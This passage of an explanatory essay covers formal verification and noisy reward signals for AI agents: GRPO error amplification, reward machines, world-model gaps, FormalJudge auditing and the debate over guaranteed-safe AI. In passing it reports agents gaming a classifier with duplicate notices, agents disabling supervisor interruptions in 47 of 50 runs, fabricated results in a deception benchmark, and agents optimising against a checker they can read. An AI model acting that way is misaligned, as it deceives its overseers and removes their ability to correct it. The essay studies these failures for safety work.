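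An agent can also learn to compensate for the classifier's misses by sending customers two notices for every refund. If errors are independent, the second notice reduces the chance of a miss from 5% to 0.25% and raises the average reward from 0.95 to 0.9975.

GRPO magnifies the error. If all eight runs in a group are correct, perfect labels give them equal scores and the model stays as it is. The faulty classifier mislabels at least one run in 34% of such groups. A single mislabelled run has an advantage of −2.65, while the other seven have +0.38. These figures are the same whether the error removes all of the run's reward or only a quarter of it, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Random errors largely cancel out over many groups, but if the classifier has a systematic tendency to miss informal wording, the model will learn to write formally.

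Constraints have a related problem. If every conversation includes a refund and the developer allows violations in at most 2% of runs, an agent that sends each notice once can't meet the limit, because the classifier reports violations in 5% of runs even when there are none. The learned multiplier keeps rising, and the agent comes under pressure to issue fewer refunds. For reporting, the developer can correct the figure:

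true rate = (measured rate − 0.05) / 0.95

A measured violation rate of 12% then corresponds to a true rate of about 7.4%.

People can estimate the classifier's error rate by labeling a sample by hand. If the classifier misses 20 out of 400 genuine notices, the true miss rate is probably between 3% and 7%. The sample should come from the trained agent's messages, because training changes how the agent writes and may lead it towards messages the classifier gets wrong.

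Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, built uncertainty into the reward machine. In one example, a robot's coffee detector is right 99% of the time, both when there is a coffee machine and when there isn't. Only 2 of the 108 cells in the building have one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a detection is genuine is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

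False alarms from the many empty cells account for the rest. If one message in 1,000 revealed another customer's details, a classifier with the same accuracy would be correct on only 9% of the messages it flagged.

Prob-IRM keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine instead of assuming that one is correct. After the detection, it assigns a probability of 0.65 to the robot having coffee. The reward at each step is the change in the probability of success minus the change in the probability of failure. Prob-IRM also learns the machine itself from noisy traces, giving less weight to the uncertain ones. It did about as well as methods with hand-written reward machines and better than a recurrent network that tracked events without a machine.

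These experiments used simulated environments and assumed that the agent always knows whether an episode has ended in success or failure. The method would also do little for a single yes-or-no label at the end of a conversation, because the probability is then only a rescaled version of the label, and GRPO's normalisation removes the rescaling. It helps more when evidence accumulates over several steps. For the support agent, replacing the classifier with a record of sent emails is a simpler solution.

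### A world model that leaves out real events

A model checker's proof covers every run of the world model, but Dantas and colleagues warn that the world model may be inaccurate. Suppose the developer's model allows a refund call to return only success or error, and the agent plans to notify the customer after a success and apologise after an error. A model checker can prove that this plan satisfies rule B.

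In practice, the payments system sometimes completes a refund an hour after the request times out. The agent treats the timeout as an error and apologises, so the customer receives a refund without a notice. The proof was correct, but the world model didn't include refunds that complete after a timeout. The same mistake is possible in the driving studies because they assume that every action succeeds.

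An event missing from the world model shows up as a violation that the proof ruled out. The developer can find missing events sooner by replaying real logs through the world model and recording every transition that is impossible in the model. If 3,000 independent conversations contain no such transition, the true rate is probably below 0.1%, but a company that handles 100,000 conversations a month could still have up to 100 conversations a month that contain one.

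Once the developer adds the timeout, the model checker returns the missed notice as a counterexample, and the agent's plan must check the refund's status before the conversation closes. A model that allows more behaviors makes proofs safer, but fewer properties can be proved. If the model allows every message to the customer to fail, no plan can guarantee a notice. The developer then has to weaken rule B, for example by requiring only an attempt to send one, or explicitly state the assumption that messages arrive and monitor whether it holds.

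### No successful run to learn from

A correct formula teaches nothing if the model never satisfies it, as probably happened with AgentLTL's tasks that combine nested loops with branching.

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* includes an extreme case, a nine-by-nine grid in which the agent must visit colours in a fixed order while avoiding walls and repeated contact with bombs. When the agent received one point for acceptance and no shaping, none of 28 training runs produced a satisfying policy within as many as two million episodes. With shaping, all 28 succeeded within 3,000 episodes. However, these runs used Q-learning, and the same shaping would do little for GRPO.

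For language models, worked examples are the more practical remedy. In *Re:Form*, the verifier accepted 2.5% of the specifications that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote before any training on Dafny, and 62.9% after it learned from about 3,000 examples. *Re:Form* sampled four answers per program. If all programs were equally hard, the share of these groups of four with no success would fall from 90% to 2%.

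A zero reward can also mean that the formula is impossible to satisfy, so the developer should sample one task many times before changing the training. If the model succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts will include at least one success about 95% of the time. If none succeeds, the developer can try to write a solution by hand to find out whether the task is possible.

A low satisfaction rate isn't always a failure either. In one gridworld from *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, a supervisor sometimes interrupts the agent, and the agent can press a button that disables the interruptions. The formula requires the agent to reach the goal without pressing the button. Agents trained on the formula satisfied it in only half of their episodes, but this was the highest possible rate. Agents trained on the ordinary task reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 training runs.

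### Formal checks as auditors

Developers can also use a formal checker to audit agents that never trained on its verdicts. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, divide this work between a language model and a solver:

1. The language model breaks the user's instructions into small factual questions about the agent's run.
2. A program reads some answers directly from the logs, and the language model supplies the rest.
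3. The language model writes a Dafny specification that combines these facts.
4. The solver Z3 determines whether the run satisfies it.

In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel stay that starts on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The $750 total meets the budget rule, but the hotel stay starts a day too early, so the solver rejects the run.

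The table compares FormalJudge with two other ways of using the same judge model, Claude Opus 4.5. In one, the model only gives a verdict, and in the other, it writes and runs Python checks. Each figure is the average accuracy over seven agent models.

| Benchmark | Simple verdict | Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe tool use) | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench (user requirements) | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
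| Deceivers (fabricated results) | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

On the deception benchmark, even a judge model with 7 billion parameters achieved over 90% accuracy on agents ten times its size.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the majority vote of three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each of which judged every run three times. Zhou and colleagues argue that language-model judges share one another's errors, but any error the panel shared would also be in their reference labels. The simple judge was a member of that panel, yet it agreed with the panel on only about 60% of the runs in Agent-SafetyBench, so verdicts seem to depend heavily on how the question is asked. The results are good evidence that breaking a judgement into parts makes it more consistent with a careful panel, but weaker evidence that it makes the judgement correct.

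Zhou and colleagues attribute most remaining errors to the language model, which can misinterpret the instructions or extract the wrong facts. Misinterpretation occurs in their own example, where the user wanted the hotel booking to start on the day of arrival, but the formula requires only that check-in be no earlier than arrival. A booking from 18 March would satisfy the formula but leave the traveller without a room for two nights. If the language model extracts the wrong fact, for instance by taking "You'll hear from us soon" as notice of a refund, the solver's logic will be valid but its premise will be false. The language model also reads text that the agent wrote, so the paper's description of the method as immune to persuasion applies only to the solver.

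The checks can also guide revision. When Claude Opus 4.5 received the specification and the violations after each attempt, its safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds. But an agent that revises against a specification it can read is optimising for the checker, as the models in *Re:Form* did, so people or a separate checker should confirm a gain this large.

### How far formal assurance can reach

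*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes formal assurance for much more powerful systems. Its framework has three parts: a world model that describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. Yan and colleagues consider their approach a key element of such a system.

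Advocates argue that tests and human ratings cover only the situations somebody thought to try, whereas a proof covers every situation the world model allows. The proof's assumptions can also be inspected. The flaw that the model checker found in the right-turn driving plan is a small-scale example that supports their argument.

Critics can accept this for refunds and traffic lights and still reject it for open-ended harm. To verify that an assistant never helps anyone cause serious injury, a world model would have to predict what readers do with the assistant's text, and replaying past logs can't validate predictions about uses nobody has tried yet. Deciding whether the proposition "this answer helps someone cause injury" is true also requires the kind of judgement that RLHF collects from people. A proof based on such premises could create confidence without adding safety. Evidence on language-model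 agents gives critics some support. Dantas and colleagues found no system with formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks, and run-time monitors offered guarantees only for single steps or short sequences.

The advocates' best answer is that a specification can be stricter than necessary, so it doesn't have to define harm. For example, it can limit a power-grid controller to actions that keep every line below its rated load. Engineers can check the model that predicts those loads against measurements. Where they are unsure of the model, they can require the safety proof to hold under several rival models and switch to a simple backup controller when events match none of them. RLHF also depends on a view of what is harmful and how the world works, but leaves both unstated.

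Critics can reply that this answer works by restricting what the system can do. People want assistants that can write about almost anything, and limiting them to provably safe text would remove most of their value. A backup controller reacts only after an unexpected event has begun, which is too late if the damage is irreversible. Errors in the premises are also likely to become harmful, because training pushes the model toward whatever the checker fails to cover.

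The advocates have the better case wherever software controls the action. A payments tool that refuses every refund without valid verification can enforce rule A without a theory of human behaviour. The critics' objection still stands for an assistant's effects on the people who read its answers. The most useful evidence against it would be a world model that predicted incidents in a large deployment before they happened.
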